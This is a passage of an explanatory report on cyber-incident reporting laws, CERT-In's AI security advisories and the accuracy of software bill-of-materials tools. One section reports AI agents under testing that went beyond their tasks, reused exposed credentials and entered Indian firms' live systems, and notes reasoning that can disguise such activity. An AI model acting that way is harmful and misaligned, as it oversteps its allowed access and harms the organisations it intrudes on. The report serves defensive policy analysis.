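In the UK, sector regulators enforce the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Operators of essential services such as energy, transport and health must manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents to their regulator within 72 hours. The maximum fine is £17 million. The regulations don't cover banks, which answer to the financial regulators.

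The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to extend this system. As introduced, the Bill adds data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. It requires a first notification of an incident within 24 hours and a full one within 72, with copies to the NCSC, and raises the maximum fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It does not require anyone to keep a bill of materials. A British bank might benefit indirectly, because data centres and IT providers would have to warn customers likely to be affected by an incident.

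### China's duty to report vulnerabilities

China's rules differ most from the others because companies have to tell the state about flaws even if nobody has exploited them. Under the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, providers of network products must report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The report names the product and version and describes how the flaw works. The regulations also restrict publication before a fix is available and forbid anyone to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's provider.

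An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a flaw in log4j, a logging library, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains the library. In December 2021, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

Early reporting gives a government time to warn users, but it also tells that government about unfixed flaws it could exploit. In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft wrote that Chinese attackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the first full year of China's reporting rule. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not prove that attackers obtained any particular flaw from a company's report.

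A separate set of measures, in force since November 2025, covers incidents and applies even to organisations that only use technology. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a major incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. Penalties come mainly from the Cybersecurity Law, which provides for warnings and fines. Neither set of rules requires a bill of materials.

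### Which powers reach a deployer

| Regime | Whom it binds | What it can demand | Deadline | Sanction | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: CERT-In | Most organisations | Incident reports, information, security measures | 6 hours for incidents | Up to one year in prison, a fine of up to one crore rupees, or both | No standing duty; CERT-In could probably demand one in an investigation |
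| US: CISA directives | Federal civilian agencies | Security measures | 3 to 60 days for most fixes under Directive 26-04 | None that CISA can impose | Not required by Directive 26-04 |
| US: CIRCIA (not yet in force) | About 316,000 organisations in critical sectors | Incident and ransom reports | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | Subpoena, then contempt of court | No |
| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers | Reports of severe incidents and exploited flaws; product documents | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, apparently from December 2027 | SBOM from December 2027, shown to authorities on request |
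| UK: 2018 Regulations | Essential services and some digital providers | Incident reports, risk management | 72 hours (24 for a first notice under the Bill as introduced) | Up to £17 million (or 4% of turnover under the Bill) | No |
| China: 2021 vulnerability rules | Providers of network products | Reports of all known flaws in their products | 2 days | Warnings and fines | No |
| China: 2025 incident measures | Network operators | Incident reports | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | Warnings and fines | No |

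A deployer mostly faces duties to report incidents. In the EU, these come from a separate law, the NIS2 Directive, which covers medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), NIS2 also covers most cloud services, which the Act largely leaves out.

A deployer can also become a manufacturer without intending to. If a European bank offered the loan-enquiry assistant only on its website, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably not apply, because it excludes websites that do not support a product's functions. But if the bank put the assistant in a mobile app for customers, the app could count as a product, and the Act would also cover the bank's remote service if the app needed it to work. The bank would then have to produce an SBOM for software it considers part of its banking service.

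The publisher of the free base model might have no duties under the Act, which does not treat free and open-source software as a commercial product if its maker earns no money from it. An open-weight model may not qualify as open-source. If it does qualify, the bank would have to exercise due diligence on a component whose publisher has no duty to document it.

### Whether a response team should also punish

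CERT-In both helps the victims of attacks and can start a prosecution against them. The British and European systems mostly separate these roles.

The case for separation is that a response team depends on companies to report incidents quickly. A company that expects a fine will consult its lawyers before reporting, and may not look hard for intrusions, since most reporting deadlines begin only when it becomes aware of one. The reports are also sensitive. At the American meetings, participants worried about CISA gathering details of companies' systems and unfixed flaws in one place. CERT-In's experience partly supports the argument, since it learned of the AI-agent intrusions through voluntary disclosures.

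On the other side, a company that hides an attack through a shared component leaves every other user of that component exposed, and voluntary reporting is likely to miss the most careless companies. An agency with both roles has the technical knowledge to judge excuses, and companies deal with only one body. CISA has had difficulty getting federal agencies to meet deadlines that lacked enforcement, but those deadlines were for changing security settings, so they are weak evidence that penalties would produce more incident reports. India's six-hour rule carried the threat of prison, yet few reports arrived on time in its first months.

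In the US, CIRCIA generally bars governments from taking regulatory action against a company using information obtained solely from its report to CISA. If CISA has to issue a subpoena, it can pass what it learns to regulators or prosecutors. This gives companies a reason to report early, though a regulator that learns the same facts from another source can still act. Section 70B of India's Act offers no comparable protection. The US approach looks better designed to encourage reporting, but no one can test it until the rule takes effect.

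The argument for separation is weaker for bills of materials, because a company draws them up as routine records and doesn't admit to a failure by handing them over. The EU lets market surveillance authorities demand SBOMs, but Article 13 gives response teams no equivalent right. In an emergency like the LiteLLM attack, a European response team might have to ask another authority or the manufacturers which products contained the malicious version, whereas CERT-In could order companies to tell it directly.

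## What CERT-In's AI advisories ask for

CERT-In issued six main documents on AI security between May 2023 and October 2026. Most of their advice is about defending ordinary computer systems against attackers who use AI. A smaller part is about securing AI that an organisation runs itself, such as the bank's loan-enquiry assistant. The documents from 2026 are far more specific than the earlier ones and set deadlines as short as 12 hours for dealing with security flaws. The advice is voluntary except where it repeats CERT-In's binding Directions of 2022, which require organisations to report incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days.

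### Early advice on chatbots

CERT-In published its first advisory on generative AI on 9 May 2023, when ChatGPT and similar chatbots were spreading quickly. According to MediaNama's *India’s cybersecurity agency warns about threats posed by AI models* (2023), CERT-In warned that criminals could use these chatbots to write malware, build fake websites and produce phishing messages. In one example, an attacker asks in their own language for a promotional email and gets back well-written English. BQ Prime's *CERT-In Issues Advisory On Security Implications Of AI-Language Based Applications; Details Here* reports that CERT-In also described uses for defenders, such as reviewing security logs and interpreting malware samples.

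Most of the precautions, such as checking web addresses, running security audits and requiring a second login step, applied to any online service. The main precaution specific to chatbots was not to type passwords or financial information into them. A commentary from the following week, *ill advised advisory*, called the document "utterly bland and meaningless". That is harsh, since the phishing example described a concrete new risk, but an organisation already following ordinary security advice would have had little to change.

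In March 2025 CERT-In turned to weaknesses in AI systems themselves. ThePrint's *Not all AI apps are safe; tech prone to attacks* lists the attacks CERT-In described, including data poisoning, model inversion and prompt injection. Model inversion extracts information about the training data from the finished model. In prompt injection, an attacker controls a model's output by hiding instructions in the text it reads.

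The advice ThePrint reports was for people who use AI apps. CERT-In suggested signing up with an anonymous account, keeping sensitive work out of online AI tools and not relying on them for critical legal or medical decisions. The bank's staff could have followed all of this, but the engineers who trained its assistant would have learned the names of several attacks without learning how to prevent them.

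### The April 2026 advisory on frontier AI

On 26 April 2026 CERT-In issued advisory CIAD-2026-0020, "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks". "Frontier AI" means the most capable current models. Governments were worried about one of them, Claude Mythos, which its American developer, Anthropic, had held back from wide release because it was so good at finding unknown flaws in software. India's finance minister had recently called a meeting about the risk to banks, according to The Indian Express' *CERT-In outlines safeguards for Indian orgs, MSMEs*.

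CERT-In told organisations to assume that attackers could exploit any new critical flaw in widely used software within hours. It therefore recommended applying critical patches within 24 hours of their release. It also asked security teams to review logs more often and watch for unfamiliar commands. It warned that older remote-access software would be an attractive target for attackers using automated tools. Mondaq adds that organisations should prepare for several attacks at once and choose their technical, legal and regulatory contacts in advance.

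In the advisory, CERT-In also suggested cheaper measures for small businesses, such as installing updates and training staff, and told individuals to verify urgent calls about money, because AI can imitate a voice or face. Little of this concerned an organisation's own AI, although CERT-In did advise small businesses to keep unverified AI tools out of their live systems.

### The Blueprint's patching deadlines

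CERT-In expanded the April warning into a 38-page plan for organisations in all sectors, *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), dated 25 May. The Indian Express pointed out that the plan does not mention Mythos, but officials were clearly still concerned about the model. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their software against Mythos. Infosys hoped to develop patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software.

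The Blueprint gives these "indicative" deadlines:

| Type of flaw | What CERT-In expects |
|---|---|
| Attackers already exploit it, and it affects "internet-facing and crown-jewel systems" | Contain immediately; patch, mitigate or remove the exposure within 12 hours where feasible |
| Critical and exposed to the outside | Patch, mitigate or remove the exposure within 1 day |
| Attackers already exploit it, and it affects internal systems | Patch or mitigate within 1 day, unless the organisation has put other controls in place and documented them |
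| Critical, on high-value internal systems | Patch or mitigate within 3 days |
| High severity | Patch or mitigate within 5 days, depending on risk |
| No patch available | Use temporary measures, such as isolating the system or switching off a feature |

"Crown jewels" are the systems an organisation can least afford to lose. CERT-In's wording does not make clear whether the 12 hours apply to every internet-facing system or only to the crown jewels among them. Express Computer's *CERT-In’s new AI cybersecurity blueprint urges 12-hour remediation for known exploited vulnerabilities* takes the narrower view, while Khaitan & Co's *CERT-In's AI Cybersecurity Blueprint* (2026) mentions only "internet-facing systems". Under the narrower reading, the bank might have 12 hours for its payment system but a day for its loan-enquiry assistant.

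The Blueprint also does not say when the 12 hours start. They could run from the public warning, from the release of a patch or from when the organisation finds the flaw in its own systems. If they run from when the organisation finds the flaw, one that checks once a month could meet the deadline and still leave a flaw open for weeks.

CERT-In recommends bills of materials for software, AI, cryptography and quantum products, partly for "rapid exposure identification", but the Blueprint's 60-day timetable doesn't mention them. In the first week, organisations are to patch critical and already exploited flaws, require a second login step for critical access and switch on security logging. They are to inventory their AI systems between days 8 and 30, and test those systems against attack between days 31 and 60. An organisation that followed the timetable literally would do its most urgent patching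 before it had a list of its AI systems.

### The Blueprint's advice on adopting AI

Chapter 12 of the Blueprint covers 16 areas of an organisation's own use of AI, from staff training to emergency shutdown. CERT-In wants organisations to approve AI tools before connecting them to other systems, assess what data each tool could expose, and look for "shadow" AI (tools that employees use without permission). It also wants them to have a fallback in case an important AI provider fails.

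Several recommendations limit what a model can do if someone manipulates it. The bank's assistant reads whatever customers type, so an attacker could try prompt injection. CERT-In recommends checking outside inputs, restricting the AI's permissions and testing it with hostile prompts. The permissions probably matter most here, because an attack that might only produce a rude or wrong answer when the assistant is limited to a public list of required documents could leak personal data if it can open every applicant's file.

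For AI agents, CERT-In asks for fixed operational boundaries, continuous monitoring and a way for people to override agents or shut them down. It also advises organisations to restrict critical actions AI takes without human approval. Elsewhere in the Blueprint, it encourages security teams to use agents themselves to respond faster. An agent that installs patches or isolates servers needs powerful access, so an organisation that follows this advice has another system it must secure under chapter 12.

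The chapter is much vaguer than the patching table. In one line, CERT-In tells organisations to "validate model provenance and integrity" but does not explain how. The AIBOM appears in the chapter on technical controls, not in this one. The bank's engineers would have to look in CERT-In's separate guidelines on bills of materials to find out what to record about their base model.

### The June 2026 guidelines for technology providers

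CERT-In's June guidelines for equipment manufacturers and technology providers give indicative times for developing patches or other protective measures. The times depend on a flaw's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. They are longer for operational technology (OT), the systems that control physical equipment such as factory machinery, than for ordinary information technology (IT).

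| Severity | AI could probably exploit it: IT | AI could probably exploit it: OT | Reported through responsible disclosure: IT | Reported through responsible disclosure: OT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (9.0–10.0) | Emergency release | 7–15 days | 5 days | 15–30 days |
| High (7.0–8.9) | 7 days | 15–30 days | 15 days | 30–60 days |
| Medium (4.0–6.9) | 14 days | 30–60 days | 30 days | 60–90 days |

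Responsible disclosure means that whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately before publishing it. A flaw reported this way may also be one that AI could exploit, and CERT-In does not say which deadline applies in that case. As AI gets better at exploiting flaws, more of them will fall under the shorter deadlines, so a cautious provider would plan for those now.

CERT-In also asks providers to supply bills of materials and update them regularly, but it does not specify a format or how often to update them. A provider could send a short PDF once a year and argue that it had complied. The document does not cite CERT-In's 2025 guidelines on bills of materials, which would have clarified some of these requirements.

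The guidelines also ask providers to look for flaws in their products using both AI and traditional methods, and to keep evidence that they did so. They ask providers to keep built-in passwords out of their products and to check public code repositories for exposed customer credentials.

CERT-In asks providers to tell it and the affected customers immediately about any flaw that scores 7 or more, and to advise them on interim protection. Customers could then restrict access to a product before a patch exists. But a widely used product may have thousands of customers, and a warning sent to all of them could also reach attackers.

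### The October 2026 incidents

On 15 October 2026 CERT-In issued an advisory on AI agents, CIAD-2026-0049, with a severity rating of "Critical". It was India's first official account of AI models breaking into the country's systems during tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026). The text on CERT-In's *Advisories* page describes two sets of incidents, one involving models under evaluation and the other involving criminals.

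In the first set, AI companies told CERT-In that models they were testing on the internet had gone beyond their tasks and entered systems used by Indian organisations. The models opened business files, including some that were confidential or contained personal data. They gained access with credentials and connection settings left in configuration files and public code repositories, and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions.

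CERT-In did not name the companies. A senior government official said the models belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic and most of the victims were in IT and financial services, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. Neither company had replied to the newspaper before publication. One victim was an IT services firm in Noida, near Delhi, that had done backend work for an American company. The agents had been working with information from the American company and reached systems linked to the Noida firm.

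In a preliminary assessment, the official described the damage as relatively limited because the AI companies had noticed the activity and alerted the government in time. The victims were fortunate in who had broken in, since a criminal with the same credentials would not have reported the intrusion.

No victim in these cases noticed the access. But CERT-In learned of the cases from the AI companies, so the sample may leave out organisations that spotted an agent and blocked it. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* reports that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its models in July, in unnamed organisations that may not have been Indian. Two of the three organisations had not detected the activity, which suggests that the third had. The Indian cases are good evidence that some organisations had poor monitoring, but they do not show how common the problem is.

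In the second set of incidents, criminals used free AI tools, originally built for security testing, to break into Indian organisations for money. CERT-In found the time between first access and final damage fell from days to a few hours. Victims that fixed only some of their weaknesses suffered another, larger attack within days. Six days earlier, CERT-In had warned lenders and payment companies about thieves who stole the digital keys that authorise payments, and said they might also have used AI.

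The weaknesses in all the recent incidents were familiar: exposed credentials, forgotten test interfaces, loose cloud permissions, unpatched software and control panels open to the internet. Aryan, in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, quotes CERT-In's conclusion that AI found and exploited them "faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers". The same weaknesses are also common in attacks without AI. *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (Mint, 2026) quotes the security company Kaspersky as saying that attackers got in through valid accounts, public-facing applications and trusted relationships in over 80% of the attacks it investigated in 2025.

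### Advice after the incidents

CERT-In gave AI developers and testing organisations seven recommendations. It asks them to block a test system's outside connections by default and allow only those the task needs. Hindustan Times reports that CERT-In wants this block enforced through the network, "not through instructions to the model". CERT-In also recommends using fake targets and credentials in tests, so that an agent that exceeds its task has nothing real to misuse.

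CERT-In asks developers to define which systems an agent may access in each task and to stop the test automatically if the agent contacts an outside system or obtains someone else's credentials. An independent human operator should also be able to stop or restart the agent, according to The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*. CERT-In wants developers to monitor agents while they work, because a model's written reasoning can make improper activity look legitimate to someone who reviews it afterwards.

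In the incidents, agents in separate tests found and reused the same exposed credential, so CERT-In asks developers to block any such credential from all future tests. If an agent gets into a real system, the developer should promptly tell the victim and CERT-In and help repair the damage.

CERT-In asks organisations that might be targets to search their code for exposed credentials and replace any they find. The search should include old versions, where a password deleted from the current version can remain readable. CERT-In also asks them to shut down unused interfaces and limit every user and program to the access they need. The advisory repeats the 2022 requirement to keep logs for 180 days. After an intrusion, it asks organisations to treat the system as compromised until a forensic examination clears it and to expect further attempts within days or weeks.

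A third group of measures is for organisations that run their own agents. CERT-In recommends a separate, short-lived identity for each task, the same default block on outside connections and a record that nobody can alter. If the bank let its assistant act on loan applications, investigators could use these measures to trace each action to a particular task.

Responsibility is less clear when one organisation's agent enters another's systems. Atul Arya, who heads the AI company Blackstraw, raised this problem in Financial Express' *CERT-In alert raises focus on agentic AI guardrails*, although he supported India's general approach of relying on existing laws and regulators. The October advisory asks developers to help victims but cannot settle whether developers owe them compensation.

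### Whether the deadlines are workable

CERT-In's 12-hour deadline is much shorter than those CISA set for American federal agencies two weeks later, which start at three days. Express Computer wrote that CERT-In's timelines might look "almost unrealistic" to organisations with old or fragmented systems. Staff may need to find every affected machine, test the patch and schedule downtime. They also risk installing a faulty patch, which can disrupt a service as much as an attack would.

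Kunal Ruvala of the security company Palo Alto Networks says that large Indian banks, telecoms operators and technology companies have become better at responding to cyber threats, but that other organisations vary widely. In Shivam's *AI-driven cyber threats are shrinking response windows*, he says that how fast an organisation responds depends partly on how well it knows what systems it has and how much of its security work it has automated. His company sells security automation, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to see how anyone could patch a system within hours without knowing it existed.

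CERT-In's qualifications make the deadlines easier to meet than some headlines suggest. An organisation can meet the target by patching the flaw, mitigating it or taking the system off the internet, although the title of Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* mentions only patching. The Blueprint adds "where feasible" and tells organisations to set priorities using lists of flaws that attackers already exploit and estimates of how likely they are to exploit others. The June guidelines also say that providers should test patches properly to avoid disrupting customers' systems.

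Disconnecting a system within 12 hours is usually possible, but the disruption varies. The bank could switch off its loan-enquiry assistant overnight and ask customers to telephone instead. Switching off its payment system would stop people from paying bills, and managers might reasonably accept some risk of attack to avoid that.

Customers may have little choice, because their deadlines are sometimes shorter than their suppliers'. Suppose a researcher privately reports a critical flaw in software that the bank uses on the internet. The June guidelines give the supplier five days to produce a patch, but under the Blueprint the bank should deal with the exposure within one day. If the bank learned of the flaw immediately, it would have to rely on temporary protection for up to four days. The gap could be longer for free software, because the June guidelines do not obviously cover its volunteer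 maintainers.

Finding flaws is also getting easier more quickly than fixing them is. Shivam reports that Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos in a month and found over 23,000 flaws, 6,202 of which it initially rated high or critical in severity. By June 2026 developers had patched 97, though Anthropic had formally reported only a fraction of the flaws to them by then. These figures show how far checking, reporting and repairing flaws can fall behind finding them.

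In August 2026, CERT-In asked a 19-year-old researcher not to publicise flaws while they were being fixed, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In asks teen researcher to hold off public vulnerability disclosures* (2026). The researcher refused and accused the agency of incompetence.

Some deadlines are hard to meet for AI systems. If the bank discovered that its base model contained a hidden trigger, there might be no patch to install, and retraining and testing a replacement could take weeks. The bank could still follow the Blueprint's advice for flaws without a patch and switch the assistant off.

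On balance, 12 hours is a reasonable target for containing the few flaws that attackers are already exploiting on exposed systems, at least for large organisations with staff on duty at night. It is too short as a general deadline for installing patches. The criminals in the October incidents needed only hours to do their damage, which supports CERT-In's case for speed, but the incidents also show the danger of a hurried and incomplete repair. The Blueprint's timetable also doesn't cover many of the weaknesses in those incidents, such as a password left in public code or a cloud account with too much access.

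## How a software bill of materials is made and used

Programs called generators make most software bills of materials (SBOMs) by examining software and listing the components they recognise. A second program, called a scanner, then checks the list against public records of security flaws. Both steps often produce errors. In a 2026 test, four popular generators missed an average of under 2% to over 73% of components, depending on the tool and the programming language. In a small manual check of scanners, 92% of the warnings were false alarms.

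### From code to list

Developers usually list the libraries a Python project needs in a project file. The bank's engineers might write that their loan-enquiry assistant needs LiteLLM, version 1.80 or later. During installation, a program called a package manager selects a version that fits and downloads it, along with LiteLLM's dependencies and their dependencies. Some package managers also write a lock file, which records the exact version of every component selected.

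Generators work best from a lock file. A project file alone may not show which version of LiteLLM the bank has or which indirect dependencies came with it. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) ran two popular generators, Syft and Trivy, on gym, an OpenAI machine-learning library. Its project file named 15 dependencies, but both tools listed only the five that had an exact version specified. After the researchers created a lock file, both tools listed the same 32 dependencies.

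Developers can also make an SBOM at other stages. CERT-In distinguishes six types:

| Type | When someone makes it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Before the software exists | Planned components |
| Source | During development | Source files and dependencies |
| Build | While tools assemble the program | Source files, dependencies and ready-made components that go into it |
| Analysed | After the build | What a tool finds by inspecting the finished program |
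| Deployed | After installation | Software installed and configured on a particular system |
| Runtime | While the program runs | Active components, including any that load only when needed |

The bank's engineers can make a source or build SBOM for their own code. If they buy a product without its source code, they may only be able to make an analysed SBOM. In an emergency they would want a deployed SBOM, because it covers what is on the bank's servers.

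CERT-In also describes five levels of detail for an SBOM. A top-level SBOM summarises the components a product uses directly, and an n-level SBOM extends a chosen number of dependency levels below them. A transitive SBOM includes indirect dependencies, a delivery SBOM covers everything in a release, and a complete SBOM lists every part with all its related information. The last three overlap, so a contract that requires one should specify what it must include.

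### What each entry contains

CERT-In wants 21 fields for every component:

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version, description, supplier, origin (such as open-source or proprietary), unique identifier |
| Relationships | Dependencies |
| Legal terms | Licence, usage restrictions |
| Security and maintenance | Known vulnerabilities, patch status, release date, end-of-life date, criticality |
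| Files | Hashes; whether the component is executable, is an archive or has a structured format |
| The record itself | Author, timestamp, comments |

The American minimum elements of 2021 had only seven fields. A generator can copy some of CERT-In's fields, such as name and version, from a lock file, but others need human judgement. Criticality depends on what the customer uses the component for, so a supplier cannot fill it in correctly for everyone. Entries for known vulnerabilities and patch status may be out of date the day after the supplier writes them.

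In the CycloneDX format, a basic entry for LiteLLM might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "litellm",
  "version": "1.82.7",
  "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "MIT"}}],
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "(64 characters)"}],
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.7"
}
```

A separate part of the file links each component to the ones it needs. Engineers can use the hash to check whether their copy of LiteLLM matches the one on the list. The assistant's base model and training messages would need their own entries, with fields designed for AI.

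The last line is a package URL, or "purl", which scanners use to look up the component. It combines the name and version with the source of the package, in this case PyPI, the main public index of Python libraries. CERT-In recommends an identifier that names the supplier instead of the source. For LiteLLM, which the company BerriAI maintains, it would be something like `pkg:supplier/BerriAI/LiteLLM@1.82.7`. A database that lists flaws under PyPI names might not recognise this identifier. The identifier would also change if another company took over LiteLLM, and someone would have to link the old one to the new one.

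CERT-In's own worked example shows how easy it is to make mistakes. For all four components it lists, the version number in the identifier differs from the one in the version field. The web server Apache Tomcat, for example, is 9.0.41 in one place and 9.0.71 in the other. Most of Tomcat's details are also one row too low, so its criticality is given as "March 22, 2025". The SHA-256 hashes have 32 characters instead of 64. A person would notice the misplaced date, but a scanner might look up the wrong version of Tomcat.

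### How much the generators miss

Researchers test a generator by comparing its output with a list they believe is correct. Recall is the share of the real components that the generator lists. Precision is the share of the generator's entries that are real components.

Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, compared four generators on 10,000 popular projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. For 600 of the projects, they used each programming language's own tools to work out the correct list. These were the average results:

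| Generator | Python: precision / recall | Java: precision / recall | JavaScript: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 34% / 57% | 47% / 38% | 88% / 87% |
| Microsoft | 44% / 66% | 79% / 98% | 88% / 80% |
| Trivy | 20% / 32% | 56% / 55% | 65% / 27% |
| Syft | 13% / 34% | 56% / 37% | 64% / 40% |

Suppose the bank's assistant, which is written in Python, has 200 components. Microsoft's tool had the best recall for Python, at 66.4%, so at that rate it would list 133 of the components and miss 67. Its precision was 44.4%, so the list would have about 300 entries, and about 167 of them would not be part of the assistant. If LiteLLM was one of the 67 missing components, the bank would get no warning about it from checking the list against a database.

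GitHub's tool listed more components than Microsoft's for Python but was less accurate, so a longer list is not necessarily a better one.

Different tools also produce very different lists for the same software. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six generators on 3,287 projects written in C/C++, Java and Python. Average agreement between two tools on a project's packages was 8% to 13%, depending on the language. Newer versions of the tools, tested a year later, showed no improvement and agreed with their own predecessors only about half the time. A bank that upgraded its generator might therefore see dozens of components appear or vanish even though nobody had changed the software.

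Some of this disagreement is over package versions and identifiers. Wang and colleagues generally counted two entries as a match only if the version or identifier agreed as well as the name. Two of the tools agreed on 76% of C/C++ packages by name alone, but on only 3% under the stricter rule. These mismatches are still a security problem because a scanner needs the right version to find the right flaws.

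Results for the same tool also vary between studies, so a buyer can't treat any of these figures as a fixed property of a tool. Microsoft's generator had a recall of 66% for Python in Bhuiyan and colleagues' test but 24% in Wang and colleagues', which used 100 different projects and another way of building the correct list. The best tool in the second test reached 58.5% but produced usable lists for only 36 of the 100 projects.

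### Why the lists differ

Many of the differences between generators come from deliberate choices. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects, each with a fresh lock file. Cdxgen found 99% of the components, Syft 44% and Trivy 33%. Syft and Trivy found fewer mainly because they left out many development dependencies, which programmers use to build or test software but do not normally ship to customers. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 components needed to run the software and none of the 4,930 needed only for development.

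Leaving out development components makes sense if the list is meant to show what runs on a customer's servers. But the attackers who tampered with LiteLLM got in through a component of its build system, the kind such a list can omit. SPDX and CycloneDX define how to describe a component but not exactly which components to list. Prado and colleagues want each entry to state whether the component is for development or for the finished product, so that users can filter the list themselves.

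Other gaps are mistakes. Cdxgen ignored any lock file in a folder named "examples". With the lock files removed, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists, which a careless reader could take to mean the software had no dependencies.

Lock files solve much of the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that when Syft and Trivy worked from lock files in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects, both tools listed every component correctly and their lists matched completely. But the test used the lock file itself as the correct list, so the result mainly shows that the tools can copy a lock file accurately. Prado and colleagues also used lock files, and in their test Trivy found only 84% of the components in Rust projects.

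Many projects have no lock file, and it can be hard to create one afterwards. Zhou and colleagues' scripts created one for 96% of the Rust projects that lacked it but only 19% of the Python projects, partly because the scripts used a single package manager for Python. Lock files also leave out code that developers copied in by hand. The literature review *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) reports that SBOMs often omitted components that were manually installed, deeply nested or dynamically loaded, and that practitioners were frustrated when critical components were missing.

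Researchers have known about these disagreements for several years. In 2023, Balliu and colleagues found that two official CycloneDX generators gave considerably different results for Java software, and in 2024 Yu and colleagues found similar problems in a study of 7,876 projects. The newer studies explain more of the causes, but they do not suggest that the tools have become consistent.

Even when a generator finds the right components, it often leaves fields empty. None of the three tools that Prado and colleagues tested listed any component's supplier. In Wang and colleagues' study, Microsoft's tool filled in the supplier field for an average of 79% of packages, but only about 10% of its entries were correct in the Python accuracy test. A company that sells software to the Indian government therefore cannot expect to complete CERT-In's 21 fields just by running a generator.

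### Matching components with known flaws

A scanner sends each component's identifier to a database such as OSV.dev, which collects known flaws in open-source software. The database returns the flaws recorded for that component and version. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) points out that a component missing from the bill of materials produces no warning, and that a wrongly identified component can produce a false warning or none.

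Leaving out a version number can inflate the number of reported flaws. When Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up version 77.0.3 of setuptools, a common Python library, OSV.dev returned two flaws. Without a version number, it returned six, because it included flaws that affected other versions. GitHub's lists led to more reported flaws than the other tools' lists in almost every language, but entries without an exact version inflated some of those totals.

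Package names also cause problems. Syft lists one Python library as "typing_extensions", while Trivy lists it as "typing-extensions". Programmers install the image-processing library OpenCV as "opencv-python" but refer to it in code as "cv2", so a tool that reads the code may look up the wrong name. Some JavaScript projects give a package a nickname. In one, Syft recorded the package's real name, "@hot-loader/react-dom", while cdxgen and Trivy recorded the nickname "react-dom", which is also the name of a different package. A scanner that used the nickname could report flaws in software that the project did not contain.

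Even accurate SBOMs lead to many false alarms, because a scanner checks whether a flawed library is present, not whether the program uses the flawed part. Zhou and colleagues gave two scanners accurate SBOMs for 16 projects and then inspected the code by hand. They confirmed nine of the 113 flaws the scanners reported. For one project, the scanners reported ten flaws in the Ruby library activesupport, mostly concerning attacks over the web, but the project never loaded the affected parts.

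The researchers then checked which flawed functions each program actually called. This cut the warnings from 113 to 42 and kept those for all nine confirmed flaws. A similar automatic check on 12 projects written in Go cut 121 warnings to 31. The check worked there because Go's vulnerability database records which functions are flawed in a form that programs can read. Most other databases describe these functions only in ordinary text, if at all.

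Sixteen projects are too few to establish a general rate of false alarms, and the researchers may have missed unusual ways to exploit some of the flaws. Ignoring every function that a program doesn't call can also be risky. The malicious versions of LiteLLM stole credentials from machines that merely installed them, so the bank would have been in danger even if its assistant had never used the library.

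### The supplier's answer

A customer usually cannot inspect a supplier's code to see whether a warning matters, so the supplier can answer with a VEX statement (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). The statement identifies the product and the flaw and gives one of four statuses:

- **Not affected:** the customer doesn't need to do anything about this flaw.
- **Affected:** the supplier recommends action.
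- **Fixed:** this version of the product contains a fix.
- **Under investigation:** the supplier does not know yet and will send an update.

Suppose a scanner reports a flaw in a document reader that the bank bought. If the supplier answers "affected", the bank can install a patch or, if there isn't one, isolate the program. If the answer is "under investigation", the bank has to decide whether to keep using the program in the meantime. CERT-In recommends that customers combine VEX statements with their SBOMs and update the SBOMs after patching. It also wants suppliers to follow each VEX statement with a detailed advisory, in a machine-readable format called CSAF, that covers the affected versions, the severity of the flaw and what to do about it.

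CERT-In illustrates the process with the 2021 flaw in log4j. According to Zhang and colleagues, this library was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. In CERT-In's account, the VEX statement came within a week and the CSAF advisory after about three weeks. Both are far too slow for an organisation trying to meet the 12-hour deadline in CERT-In's 2026 Blueprint. The example uses the status "Exploitable", which is not one of CERT-In's four options.

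VEX is only a format for reporting a conclusion, and Zhou and colleagues note that it does not check whether the conclusion is true. The supplier has to do the analysis, and answering "not affected" saves it the most work. Volunteers who maintain free libraries may not want the extra task. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) reports a very small survey of open-source maintainers. Three respondents saw at least some benefit in adding vulnerability information to SBOMs, while the other two disagreed because other tools can already scan SBOMs continuously. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not require VEX.

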